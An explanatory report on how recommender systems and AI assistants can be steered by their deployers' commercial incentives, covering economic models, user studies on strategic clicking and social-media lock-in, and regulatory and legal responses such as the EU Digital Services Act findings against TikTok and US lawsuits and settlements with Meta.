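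Getting voters to talk at all may be the harder part. The researchers paid their participants, who talked for a median of 14 minutes in the attitude experiments. Few people would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid. A feed has less influence each time someone uses it, but it already has an audience that opens it every day for other reasons. A general-purpose chatbot also has such an audience, and some of its users ask it about politics.

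The experiments measured what models can do when told to persuade. They don't show that any company gives its public chatbot such instructions, but they do show why it would matter if one did. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns had equal access to the best models, the companies that build the models could still favor one side by deciding which positions they will argue for.

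## How users respond to a recommender they distrust

Most people in the book-buying and political experiments didn't notice that anyone was steering them. A user who does suspect it can believe less of what she is told. This protects her, but she also misses information she could have used, and the deployer is worse off too.

### Discounting what a biased adviser says

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information a sender can convey to a receiver who has this kind of suspicion. In their model, the sender knows something that the receiver needs to choose an action. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver can't check it. Both know that the sender wants the action to be higher than the receiver's best choice by a fixed amount, the bias b.

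Suppose a shop can tell from a user's answers how much she ought to spend on a laptop. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The shop always wants her to spend $100 more than that, so b is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. She can't trust any exact figure the shop gives, because the shop would add $100 if she believed the figure, and $200 if she subtracted $100 to correct for that.

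The customer can trust a vaguer message from the shop, even though it wants her to spend $100 more than the right amount. Suppose the right amount is between $0 and $1,000, and the shop says only "basic" or "advanced". She takes "basic" to mean below $300 and spends the middle of the range, which is $150 after "basic" and $650 after "advanced". If the right amount is $250, the shop wants her to spend $350, which is closer to $150 than to $650, so it truthfully says "basic". If the right amount is $350, the shop wants her to spend $450, which is closer to $650, so it truthfully says "advanced".

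The cut has to be at $300. If it were at $500, the user would spend $750 when the shop said "advanced" and $250 otherwise. If she ought to spend $450, the shop would want her to spend $550, which is closer to $750 than to $250, so it would mislead her by saying "advanced".

When every right amount is equally likely, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the spending it wants, the largest possible number of distinct messages is the smallest integer at or above

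−1/2 + 1/2 √(1 + 2/b)

At b = 0.1 the formula gives 1.79, which rounds up to two possible messages. At b = 0.25 it gives exactly 1, so the shop always sends the same message. That message gives the shopper no information, so she ignores it and spends $500.

The next table shows what each side loses. A "typical miss" is the root-mean-square difference between what she spends and what that side wants her to spend.

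| Shop's bias | Messages | User's typical miss | Shop's typical miss | Shop's miss if she knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 7 | $57 | $58 | $10 |
| $50 | 3 | $126 | $136 | $50 |
| $100 | 2 | $176 | $202 | $100 |
| $250 | 1 | $289 | $382 | $250 |

In every row, the shop would do better if it could commit to telling the truth. It can't, because once the customer believed it, it would gain by exaggerating a little. The feed in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model profited from its reader's trust because it could commit to a rule that she knew. When a shop can't commit, the customer's suspicion hurts the shop even if its bias is small. For example, a bias of $10 leaves her with a typical error of $57.

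The table also shows the best outcome the two sides can achieve. For any bias, there is another equilibrium in which the user ignores everything the shop says, so the shop has no reason to say anything informative. A shop with a small bias can get stuck in this equilibrium, and saying that it has become more honest won't help, because a dishonest shop would say the same.

These results depend on the user knowing the recommender's bias and being unable to check what it tells her. Reviews, returns and the prospect of repeat business let a shop convey more information. A user who doesn't suspect bias, by contrast, gets a message that sounds precise and acts on it.

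### Training the feed

A user who knows that the system learns from her clicks can choose them partly for their effect on what she will see next.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this. They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions each. The player chose songs at random, so nothing the participants did changed what they heard. The researchers told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the music people like in general. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new.

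Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who had heard about listening time. The listening-time group also rated three fewer songs than the group that had learned nothing new, although the listening-time instructions didn't mention ratings. Those participants seem to have concluded that ratings no longer mattered much, so the gap probably isn't only a result of people doing what the instructions hinted at.

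People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, and skipped three more songs within five seconds. They also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues conclude that these participants gave up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster. Expecting a personal result may also have made them more attentive, which would produce some of the same clicks without any planning. Participants over 35 adapted about as much as younger ones, although the researchers had expected younger people to adapt more.

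It is less clear how many people do this outside a laboratory. When Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it, about 47% described doing so. But ChatGPT sorted the written answers, and its count varied widely over ten runs. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed people about TikTok and found that nearly 60% deliberately curated their feeds. Both surveys recruited people who do paid tasks online, who may know more about algorithms than most users.

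Participants described a wide range of tactics in their written answers. One gave a thumbs-up to a song he hated because he wanted to hear more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, for fear of getting nothing else, or kept several YouTube accounts so that a link from a friend wouldn't affect their recommendations. One left videos playing in an empty room to stay unpredictable.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a research agenda, predicts that most users will not behave strategically. But it adds that users might try to counteract a recommender if they believed it was promoting content regardless of their interests. If that is right, strategic behavior should become more common as users lose trust, and a deployer that promotes its own choices more heavily will get data that reflects users' preferences less accurately.

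### Skipping what one likes

Haupt and colleagues show that users can have reason to mislead a platform even when its goals match theirs exactly. In their model, the platform first observes what a new user consumes and then settles on what to recommend.

A version of their example has three kinds of clip. Most people like football and comedy, while a minority like comedy and bell-ringing. A new user from the minority enjoys nine in ten comedy clips, nine in ten bell-ringing clips and no football clips. During the trial period, the platform offers her one clip on average, and each clip is equally likely to be any of the three kinds. Afterwards, it shows her bell-ringing if she watched any bell-ringing or watched nothing, and football otherwise. Each clip she enjoys in the trial is worth 1 to her, and what she sees afterwards counts twice as much.

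If she watches the comedy clips she likes, she gains 0.3 on average during the trial. But there is a 19% chance she will finish the trial having watched some comedy and no bell-ringing. The platform would then give her football, and she would lose 1.8. The expected loss is about 0.35, more than the 0.3 she gains, so she skips comedy she would have enjoyed.

The platform treats comedy as a sign of a football fan partly because bell-ringing fans avoid it. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups of users, a member of a group that distorts its behaviour would be at least as well off if the rest of the group behaved honestly. No single user can make the others do so, and each bell-ringing fan who skips comedy makes it riskier for the others to watch it.

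Personalisation doesn't help her in this example. She likes comedy as much as bell-ringing, so if the platform showed everyone comedy, she would be just as well off after the trial and could watch what she liked during it. Football fans would be slightly worse off, since they like football a little more than comedy.

Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will watch niche clips they dislike. This doesn't follow from the platform's rule in their example, because skipping comedy is already enough to get the niche feed. But people in both surveys reported watching such clips, perhaps because they didn't know the rule and wanted to be sure of getting the feed.

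### What happens to the deployer's data

In the music experiment, a sentence about the algorithm raised the number of ratings by about 80%, even though the pool of songs was the same for everyone. Likes, which deployers usually treat as evidence about the song, may therefore mean something different when collected under a different algorithm.

Users who give likes to steer their recommendations can mislead a company that compares two versions of its product. Suppose a streaming service tries a new ranking and the number of likes rises by 20%. Listeners may prefer the new songs, or they may find the recommendations worse and like the few good ones more often to correct the ranking. The service would adopt the new ranking in either case. To tell which explanation is right, it would need evidence that users don't expect to affect their recommendations, such as an anonymous survey.

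Strategic clicking can benefit the deployer too. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) describes a user who enjoys a few comedy videos unlike the rest of what she watches. If she clicks on them, the platform will misjudge her main interests, so she avoids them. This makes her behaviour simpler for the platform to interpret, and both she and the platform end up better off.

Some of the music listeners reported trying to make their tastes clearer, and others reported trying to hide them. A log doesn't record which a user was doing. If she gives a thumbs-up to a song she finds mediocre by a band she loves, the system correctly learns that she likes the band, but it also wrongly learns that she likes the song.

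Shaping a feed also takes self-control. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users who commit to a way of engaging before the algorithm responds. This would give a user the power to commit, which the laptop shop lacked. But the Reels viewer who meant to stop at eleven couldn't keep to a plan for an hour and a half, and ignoring tempting clips for weeks would be harder.

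### Users who act together

One user's clicks also affect what other people see, because many recommenders infer a person's tastes from those of similar users. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other users' feeds. Some users organise large campaigns to do this. On TikTok, for example, readers have encouraged one another to engage with books by marginalised authors whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

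Fedorova and colleagues model a platform that can learn only the strongest patterns of taste among its users. In the simplest case, where a group of people all give one item the same rating and rate nothing else, the strength of the pattern is the rating multiplied by the square root of the number of people. (Mathematicians call this strength a singular value.)

Suppose 100 readers each give a bestseller a rating of 5, so their pattern has a strength of 50. Nine other readers each give a niche novel a 5, for a strength of 15. If the platform ignores patterns weaker than 20, it learns nothing about those nine readers and recommends the bestseller to them.

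Suppose 20 of the bestseller's readers also give the niche novel a 4, although it doesn't interest them. The second-strongest pattern in the data then rises in strength to 21.6, so the platform keeps it and recommends the niche novel to the nine readers who want it. The other 20 still get the bestseller because they rated it higher.

A campaign can be too small or too large to work. If the 20 volunteers gave the novel a 3, the pattern's strength would reach only 19.0 and the campaign would fail. If all 100 readers of the bestseller gave the novel a 4, the strength would fall to 11.6, below where it started. The novel would then look like another book that the bestseller's readers enjoy, and the separate taste of the nine would be harder to detect.

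The platform can gain from such a protest. If its payoff is the total of all ratings, the volunteers raise it from 545 to 625, about 15%. Fedorova and colleagues prove that a successful campaign of this kind also benefits a platform whose only goal is accurate recommendations. The model leaves out the burden on the volunteers, who in practice have to spend time on books they don't want.

A test using data from the book site Goodreads supports the basic idea. The researchers trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then altered the training data to simulate 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books joining a campaign for ten niche ones. The campaign could significantly improve recommendations for the readers it was meant to help while barely affecting the model's overall accuracy, though few real campaigns could enlist so many people.

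In these cases, the users are correcting a mistake that the platform would also like to correct. The results don't show that users could make a platform give up revenue. If the bestseller's publisher paid for its position, the platform could learn exactly what the nine readers wanted and still recommend the bestseller. People with worse motives can also use the technique, such as sellers who promote their products with fake accounts or groups that organise bad reviews of a rival's products.

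### Staying because everyone else stays

A user who can't improve a recommender can leave it. In the laptop example, her outside option was worth 3 whatever other customers did. On a social network, its value depends on what other users do, because leaving while all her friends stay can be worse for her than if the network had never existed.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic measure, the students valued both apps highly.

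The researchers then asked users about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including the users' own accounts. On average, users were willing to pay $28 for this to happen with TikTok and $10 with Instagram.

Together, the two sets of answers imply these average values for a user, compared with everyone leaving:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
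| Everyone leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone stays, including her | −$28 | −$10 |
| She leaves and the others stay | −$87 | −$57 |

She would be best off in the first row, but she can't bring about that outcome alone. If the others stay, leaving costs her another $59 or $47, so she stays too, which makes it harder for the next person to leave.

This makes the outside option a weaker restraint on the deployer. The platform can keep users by making life without it worse instead of improving the feed, for instance by becoming the only place where a student society announces its events. Its retention figures will look the same either way, and so will survey results on how much people would need to be paid to leave.

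The amounts are less certain than the direction of the result. Students at one university have unusually closely connected social lives, and older users might lose less by leaving on their own. Four weeks is also too short for a group of friends to settle on another app, so the experiment may overstate how much a person would lose by leaving for good. The results are also averages, and some students preferred that everyone stay. Still, many students would pay for everyone to leave, so the fact that users haven't left doesn't by itself show that they are content.

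### Software that chooses for the user

A user may have options besides accepting one platform's recommendations or leaving. She can already get a chatbot to ignore its sponsors with a short request, and a software assistant could compare offers from many platforms for her.

In the model of such an assistant by Zheng and colleagues, each platform has an item with a true value to the user between 0 and 1, and chooses how much to exaggerate:

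Claim = true value + λ × (1 − true value)

An honest platform sets λ to 0, and one that always claims a perfect fit sets it to 1. Suppose 20 platforms compete and the assistant takes their claims at face value. If 19 claim a perfect fit, the last has at most a one in 20 chance of being selected, and claiming a lower fit reduces that chance. So no platform gains by becoming honest first, and the claims end up as uninformative as the single message in Crawford and Sobel's model.

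To counter exaggeration, the assistant keeps a running estimate of how much each platform exaggerates and subtracts it from that platform's next claim. In the main tests, the assistant moves this estimate one-fifth of the way towards the latest exaggeration after each purchase.

Suppose platform A's items are worth 0.9 to the user and platform B's are worth 0.4, but both platforms always claim their items are worth 1. After one purchase from B, the assistant has seen an exaggeration of 0.6, so B's record rises to 0.12 and its score falls to 0.88. After five purchases from B, its score is about 0.60. A's score never falls below 0.9. The assistant can therefore tell the two apart even though neither platform has become more honest.

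Learning this way is slow, because each purchase provides information about only one platform. In one controlled market, Zheng and colleagues calculated how many purchases would guarantee that the average user did better than with her original platform. The number was 357 with four platforms, 1,465 with 16 and 3,034 with 32.

The guarantee is cautious because it must hold however platforms vary their exaggeration within set limits. In a simulation with 16 platforms, users were clearly ahead by the 128th purchase. A user might choose that many songs in a week, but wouldn't buy that many laptops. If assistants shared their records, each user could learn from other people's purchases, but sellers would then have a reason to fill the shared record with false reports, as they do with reviews.

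Zheng and colleagues also simulated larger markets in which platforms learned from experience how much to exaggerate. The table shows results for 16 platforms and 4,096 purchases, given as the average change in a user's value per purchase compared with staying on her original platform.

| Simulated market | No record of exaggeration | With a record |
|---|---|---|
| Invented items | −0.039 | +0.048 |
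| Amazon products, valued by how closely they match the user's interests | −0.014 | −0.008 |
| The same products, valued by predicted ratings | +0.006 | +0.009 |

The record helped in all three cases, but it didn't always make the assistant worth using. Even in the first market, about a third of users did worse than on their original platform. In the second market, the interval for the difference runs from −0.0160 to 0.0004, which just includes zero.

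Exaggeration explains little of the shortfall in the second market. Even if the assistant had known every item's true value, its users would have been about 0.007 worse off. The best of the 16 offers was only 0.039 better than the original platform's, and users lost 0.046 because the model makes the assistant's choices partly random. With less randomness, the average gain was positive but too small to distinguish from zero. An assistant therefore needs to choose accurately when the offers are nearly equal, which is also when users have the least to gain from using an assistant.

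The third row shows how much the answer depends on the measure of value. Neither measure is a good stand-in for satisfaction. Among the few ratings available for checking, how well a product matched a user's interests was only weakly related to her rating of it, and in one group the relationship was slightly negative. The model that predicted ratings was no more accurate than a simpler one that ignored individual taste. So the simulations support keeping a record of exaggeration, but they don't show whether a real shopper would gain by using an assistant.

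Zheng and colleagues also assume that the assistant works only for its user. In practice a company would probably supply the assistant, and that company could accept commissions from the platforms the assistant compares. The user would then face a second deployer, which could see her purchases on every platform, and she would have to decide how far to discount its advice too.

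## Ways to bring the deployer's payoff closer to users' interests

The laptop shop earned most by giving C, the worst laptop, a flattering presentation. To change that, someone has to alter what the shop's system maximises, who pays the shop, how it may influence customers, or what it loses when a customer is harmed. The table shows one remedy of each kind, using the same acceptance rates as before.

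| Remedy | Laptop the shop shows | Shop's expected income | User's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C, presented flatteringly | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| The system may recommend only laptops worth more to her than her outside option | B | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| She pays the shop a fee of 5, and it gives up commissions | A | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| A rule bans the flattering presentation | B | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| The shop pays a penalty of 1.5 for each C it sells | B | 2.8 | 5.8 |

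The penalty works because it lowers what the shop earns from C to 0.6 × 4.5, or 2.7, slightly less than it earns from B. Three of the remedies move the user only from C to B, because B leaves her better off than buying nothing and so breaks no rule. The fee gives the shop a reason to show A only if the user would notice that B was second best and stop paying.

### Ranking by what users say they want

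A platform can add a prediction of the user's survey answer to its ranking score. Suppose a clip of neighbours quarrelling would earn a site 5 in advertising, and the viewer would probably rate it 2 out of 5. A woodworking clip would earn 4, and she would rate it 4.5. With the score

Score = expected revenue + w × predicted rating

the woodworking clip comes first once w is above 0.4, and the site gives up 1 in revenue to show it. If w is 0.1, the quarrel still wins by 5.2 to 4.45. A site can therefore say truthfully that it uses survey answers in its ranking when they hardly ever change the order. Outsiders who can't see w have no easy way to check.

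Some of the lost revenue may come back because satisfied users return. Meta judged its survey-trained ranking for Reels by whether people came back more often. But a company that keeps only the survey-based changes that also raise use will reject the ones that would cost it revenue, and those are the cases where its interests differ from its users'.

In one field experiment, researchers moved hostile political posts down people's X feeds, and time spent didn't change significantly. In another, time spent fell a lot when researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. Twitter users surveyed by Milli and colleagues also rated recent tweets slightly lower than ranked ones. So demoting a particular kind of post that upsets people seems to reduce time spent much less than giving up ranking, and is probably better for users too. Neither experiment ranked by survey answers, though,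 so they are only indirect evidence of how doing so would affect time spent.

Uğurel and Yabe's test filters out outings that are too likely to leave the user worse off. The deployer can keep its engagement score and recommend the highest-scoring outing that passes. Suppose a concert has a score of 5 and a 60% chance of being worth the trip, while a nearby park has a score of 2 and a 90% chance. The system recommends the concert if it requires a 50% chance, the park if it requires 80%, and nothing if it requires 95%. The filter protects users but loses the deployer bookings, and the deployer can evade it by overestimating the chance that an outing is worth the trip.

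They tested the idea in a simulation because nobody can observe what a real user would have experienced without the recommendation. They also think that withholding recommendations from randomly chosen people raises ethical and commercial concerns. The commercial concern is probably the bigger obstacle, since Twitter kept a randomly chosen group of users on the chronological feed for years. Such a comparison could show whether recommendations help people on average, but not whether a particular recommendation helped a particular person.

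### Why asking users has its own biases

People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Suppose 1,000 people watch a clip, and 700 are glad they did while 300 regret it. If 2% of the glad viewers and 6% of the regretful ones answer a survey, the platform gets 14 good ratings and 18 bad ones, and wrongly concludes that most viewers disliked the clip. The platform can correct for differences it can see, such as age or how often people open the app, but it can't easily correct for this one, because whether people answer depends on the feeling it is trying to measure.

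Users who have left also don't give ratings. If a feed drives away everyone who dislikes quarrels, the average rating of quarrels will go up.

The timing and wording of the questions matter too. The Reels viewer might rate a clip five out of five at midnight and regret the whole evening at breakfast. Asking about each clip wouldn't capture that regret, because no single clip kept her up. Asking the next morning about the whole session would get closer to her considered preference, but the system would have to spread one answer over eighty minutes of clips, and she may not remember most of them.

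The great majority of users never answer survey questions, so a platform also has to train a model to predict their answers. The model relies largely on behaviour, which brings back some of the errors in behavioural data. Once creators know that ratings affect their reach, some will ask viewers for five stars at the end of their clips.

### Charging users instead of advertisers

Changing the recommender's target doesn't change how the deployer makes money. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy makes this complaint about Meta's August legal settlement with American states. It argues that designs that hold young people's attention are a product of the advertising business rather than a fault in it.

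A subscription removes the direct reward for attention. In the invented example based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions with the least moreish clips lasted 10 clips and were worth 20 to the user, while sessions with a moreishness of 0.9 lasted 19 clips and were worth 11. A site that earns 1 from adverts on each clip therefore earns more from the longer sessions (19 rather than 10), while a site that charges users what a session is worth to them earns more from the shorter ones (20 rather than 11).

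The laptop shop could make a similar bargain. Dropping its commissions costs it 3.6, and seeing A instead of C is worth 6.9 to the user, so any fee between those amounts leaves both better off. The main difficulty is that the user has to believe the shop has stopped taking commissions. A shop that charged her 5 and kept taking 6 from the maker of C would do even better, and she might never find out.

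The bargain also relies on people paying according to what a service is really worth to them. Allcott and colleagues found that people foresee only some of their own overuse, so they may pay for a month of an app expecting to watch for half an hour a day, then watch for longer.

A subscription company may also pursue overuse by mistake. Suppose subscribers who watch 20 hours a month renew 95% of the time, and those who watch 5 hours renew 80% of the time. A manager may conclude that hours produce renewals and turn on autoplay. But people who love the catalogue probably both watch more and renew more. If so, autoplay will add hours without adding renewals, and the viewers will lose sleep for nothing. The company has little reason to look into this, because streaming an extra hour costs it very little. (If streaming were expensive, its favourite customer would be somebody who pays every month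 and has forgotten that she subscribed.)

A subscription fee is an especially poor measure of a social network's value, because people may pay it to avoid being left out. On average, the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment would have paid for everyone to lose TikTok, but many of them might also have paid a sizeable fee to avoid losing it alone.

Fees exclude people who can't pay, which is the main argument for adverts. There is also little direct evidence that subscriptions change rankings. Paid and free services usually differ in their catalogues and customers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of payment.

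### Labels and interface rules

A "Sponsored" label is meant to make users harder to steer, but it doesn't change what the deployer gains from each choice. The deployer loses little by adding one, apparently because many users choose sponsored products anyway. In the experiment with book buyers, more than half of the people who saw warnings and labels still chose a sponsored book.

One problem is that a label gives users little information. All three makers in the laptop example pay the shop a commission, so all three laptops would carry the same label. To discount the shop's advice, a user would need to know that C pays 6 and A pays 1.

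The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, goes further in three of its articles. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Under the article, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may issue guidance on practices including giving one choice more prominence than another, asking again after a user has already chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Requiring users to go through four screens and a phone call to remove laptop C from the basket would be an obvious target. But the article doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data-protection law, so other laws govern many familiar tricks.

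Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If it offers several ways to order the feed, users must be able to switch between them easily. A platform can comply without publishing its weights. In the example with X's formula, post A ranked first when replies had a weight of 13.5, and post B ranked first when that weight was 5.0. "Replies count most, then reposts, then likes" describes both versions accurately, so a user who read it in the terms could not tell which post would rank first.

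Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. This could be a chronological feed, but a list of the most popular clips in the country would also qualify, even if many of those clips showed quarrels.

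### Options that few people choose

The more people use an alternative feed, the more it reduces the deployer's payoff. Suppose people who switch spend 20% less time on the app. If 1% of users switch, total time falls by 0.2%, and if 25% switch, it falls by 5%. The deployer therefore has a reason to put the option several menus deep or make the alternative dull.

Take-up of optional alternatives varies widely. An internal document cited at a trial in Los Angeles put the share of teenagers who used Meta's optional daily time limit at 1.1%, according to The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*. In the experiment with X's feed, 24% of participants were already using the chronological version before it began. The two figures are hard to compare because they cover different features, and because teenagers differ from adults who volunteer for a study. Still, X made it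 fairly easy to switch feeds, and some people did use the alternative.

Offering users a chronological feed may not benefit them. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, who says that few people change their defaults and that users dislike chronological feeds. She would rather let users build a feed from topics and people they choose. This would bring the recommender's target closer to users' stated preferences, and her view fits the finding that Facebook's chronological feed showed people much more material from untrustworthy sources. But users would have to do more work, and those who most need a different feed late at night may be the least likely to do it.

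### The European case against TikTok

The Act's duties on risk could affect feeds more deeply than its duties on choice. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them.

On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission believes a constant supply of new clips could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

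A second finding followed on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the reasoning has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

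In the November finding, as Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains, the Commission thinks that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' requests to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find, test the algorithm regularly and stop using viewing time as a signal.

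A "not interested" button can fail if the feed gives it too little weight. Suppose a feed scores each clip by the seconds it expects a user to watch, minus 40 times the probability that she presses the button. She would watch a dieting clip for 30 seconds and has a 20% chance of pressing the button, so the clip scores 22. She would watch a woodworking clip for 15 seconds and has a 1% chance of pressing it, so that clip scores 14.6. The feed ranks the dieting clip first, although she is 20 times as likely to object to it. The order changes only if the multiplier rises from 40 to about 79.

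Disabling viewing time as a signal would remove this problem, but it would also remove the signal that users give with the least effort, so people who never press anything might get a worse feed. TikTok might also recover similar information from other behaviour, such as whether a user replays a clip or how quickly she swipes to the next one. A rule against one signal is easier to evade than a rule about results, such as how often the feed shows dieting clips to people who have asked for fewer.

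Both findings are still preliminary. The Czech broadcaster ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* lists the February finding as one of several stages of an investigation that also produced a July finding on the protection of minors. The part on advertising transparency ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from TikTok, so the company could perhaps settle the design questions the same way. TikTok rejects the November finding too. In a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, it says the Commission has distorted how the platform works and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

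If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in sales in 2025, and 6% of that is about $11 billion, which is large enough to influence design. However, nine months after the February finding, the Commission had not issued a final decision or fined TikTok.

### The Los Angeles verdict

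American plaintiffs have tried to make harmful design expensive by suing. In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles decided the first of these cases to reach trial. A 20-year-old woman called Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had damaged her mental health. Duffy (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, reports that the jury found Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, known the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm. The jury put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube.

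The jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, rejected requests by Meta and Google to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July.

One verdict of this size barely changes the payoff from a feed. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). If Meta paid $4.2 million, which is 70% of the total, it would take in that much revenue in about 11 minutes. But Kaley's case was the first of more than 1,500 similar ones. If every plaintiff won the same amount and Meta paid the same share, it would owe about $6.3 billion, or 3% of a year's revenue. Most plaintiffs would not win as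 much, and a large company can afford 3%. It would give more weight to the risk that new users would keep suing until it changed the design.

That risk remains hard to judge, because no second jury has decided one of these teenagers' claims. Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, reports that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, ended the second Los Angeles trial by settling shortly after jury selection began. The next two teenagers in line after Kaley had settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district due for trial had settled with all the companies. Lawyers expect the next test trials in March 2027. Settlements compensate the people who sued, but they don't show other companies which designs a jury would condemn.

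### Whether American courts have changed the feed

New Mexico came closest to getting an order. In March, a jury there fined Meta $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young people. In August, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers harms such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. He compared the harm to pollution that drifts out of a factory and burdens families, schools and hospitals (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). This resembles the economic argument that a factory will produce too much smoke if it pays nothing for the harm.

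A judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to limit teenagers to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, about three hours a day. He also ordered it to hide counts of likes and to pause notifications at night and during school hours. He declined the state's request to order changes to Meta's algorithms, which the state said created harmful feedback loops (Engadget, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). Critics in Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) point out that the order also doesn't restrict autoplay or infinite scroll. The order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta says it will appeal.

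Under the settlement that Meta reached with 47 states and several other jurisdictions on 26 August, teenagers will be able to choose a feed without personalised recommendations as their default, and their parents will be able to require it. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta also agreed to an independent auditor. The deal needed a court's approval, and the judge indicated that she would probably give it. Meta would then be under a court order, to which it had agreed, to offer another feed. The order would not change how Meta ranks its main feed.

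A time limit can still affect that ranking. Once a teenager has used up her two hours, another moreish clip earns Meta nothing, so Meta has less to gain from making clips harder to stop watching. Meta could respond by earning more from each minute, for example by showing more adverts. Meta also says teenagers will get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, such interruptions help most when clips are very moreish.

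Teenagers can evade the limit by claiming to be adults, so the settlement requires Meta to check ages. They can also switch apps. A limit on Instagram alone would cost Meta money and might send them to TikTok. The settlement tries to address this by tying part of Meta's payment to whether its competitors accept similar terms. Meta owes the states at least $12 billion. If its competitors accept, Meta owes about $5 billion more and its own daily limit falls to one hour.

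In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty for imposing rules on its competitors. TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, worth $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's promises about its product weak compared with Meta's. That shows a danger in the arrangement, because once a state's income depends on how many others sign, its officials have a reason to accept terms that TikTok finds easy to offer.

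Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta also owes most of that money for past conduct, regardless of what its feed does next. Its future behaviour depends more on the auditor and the threat of further lawsuits than on the payment.

Lawsuits may lead companies to stop studying whether their users are unhappy, for fear that the findings will be used against them. The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research, as the privacy group EPIC notes, and the Los Angeles jury found that the companies had known of the danger. The European duty to assess risks helps because it makes failing to assess them an offence in itself.

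### The companies' defence and the free-speech objection

Meta's main answer is that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is a reasonable point about individual cases, because someone who had a hard childhood and used four apps might have become depressed without any of them, and a jury can't see how Kaley would have fared without them. The argument is weaker against rules for everyone, because a design can raise the rate of harm across millions of users even if nobody can tell which of them it harmed.

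YouTube's claim that it is a streaming service and not social media makes little difference to the model. A video site that earns more when people keep watching, and starts the next clip automatically, has the same incentive under either label.

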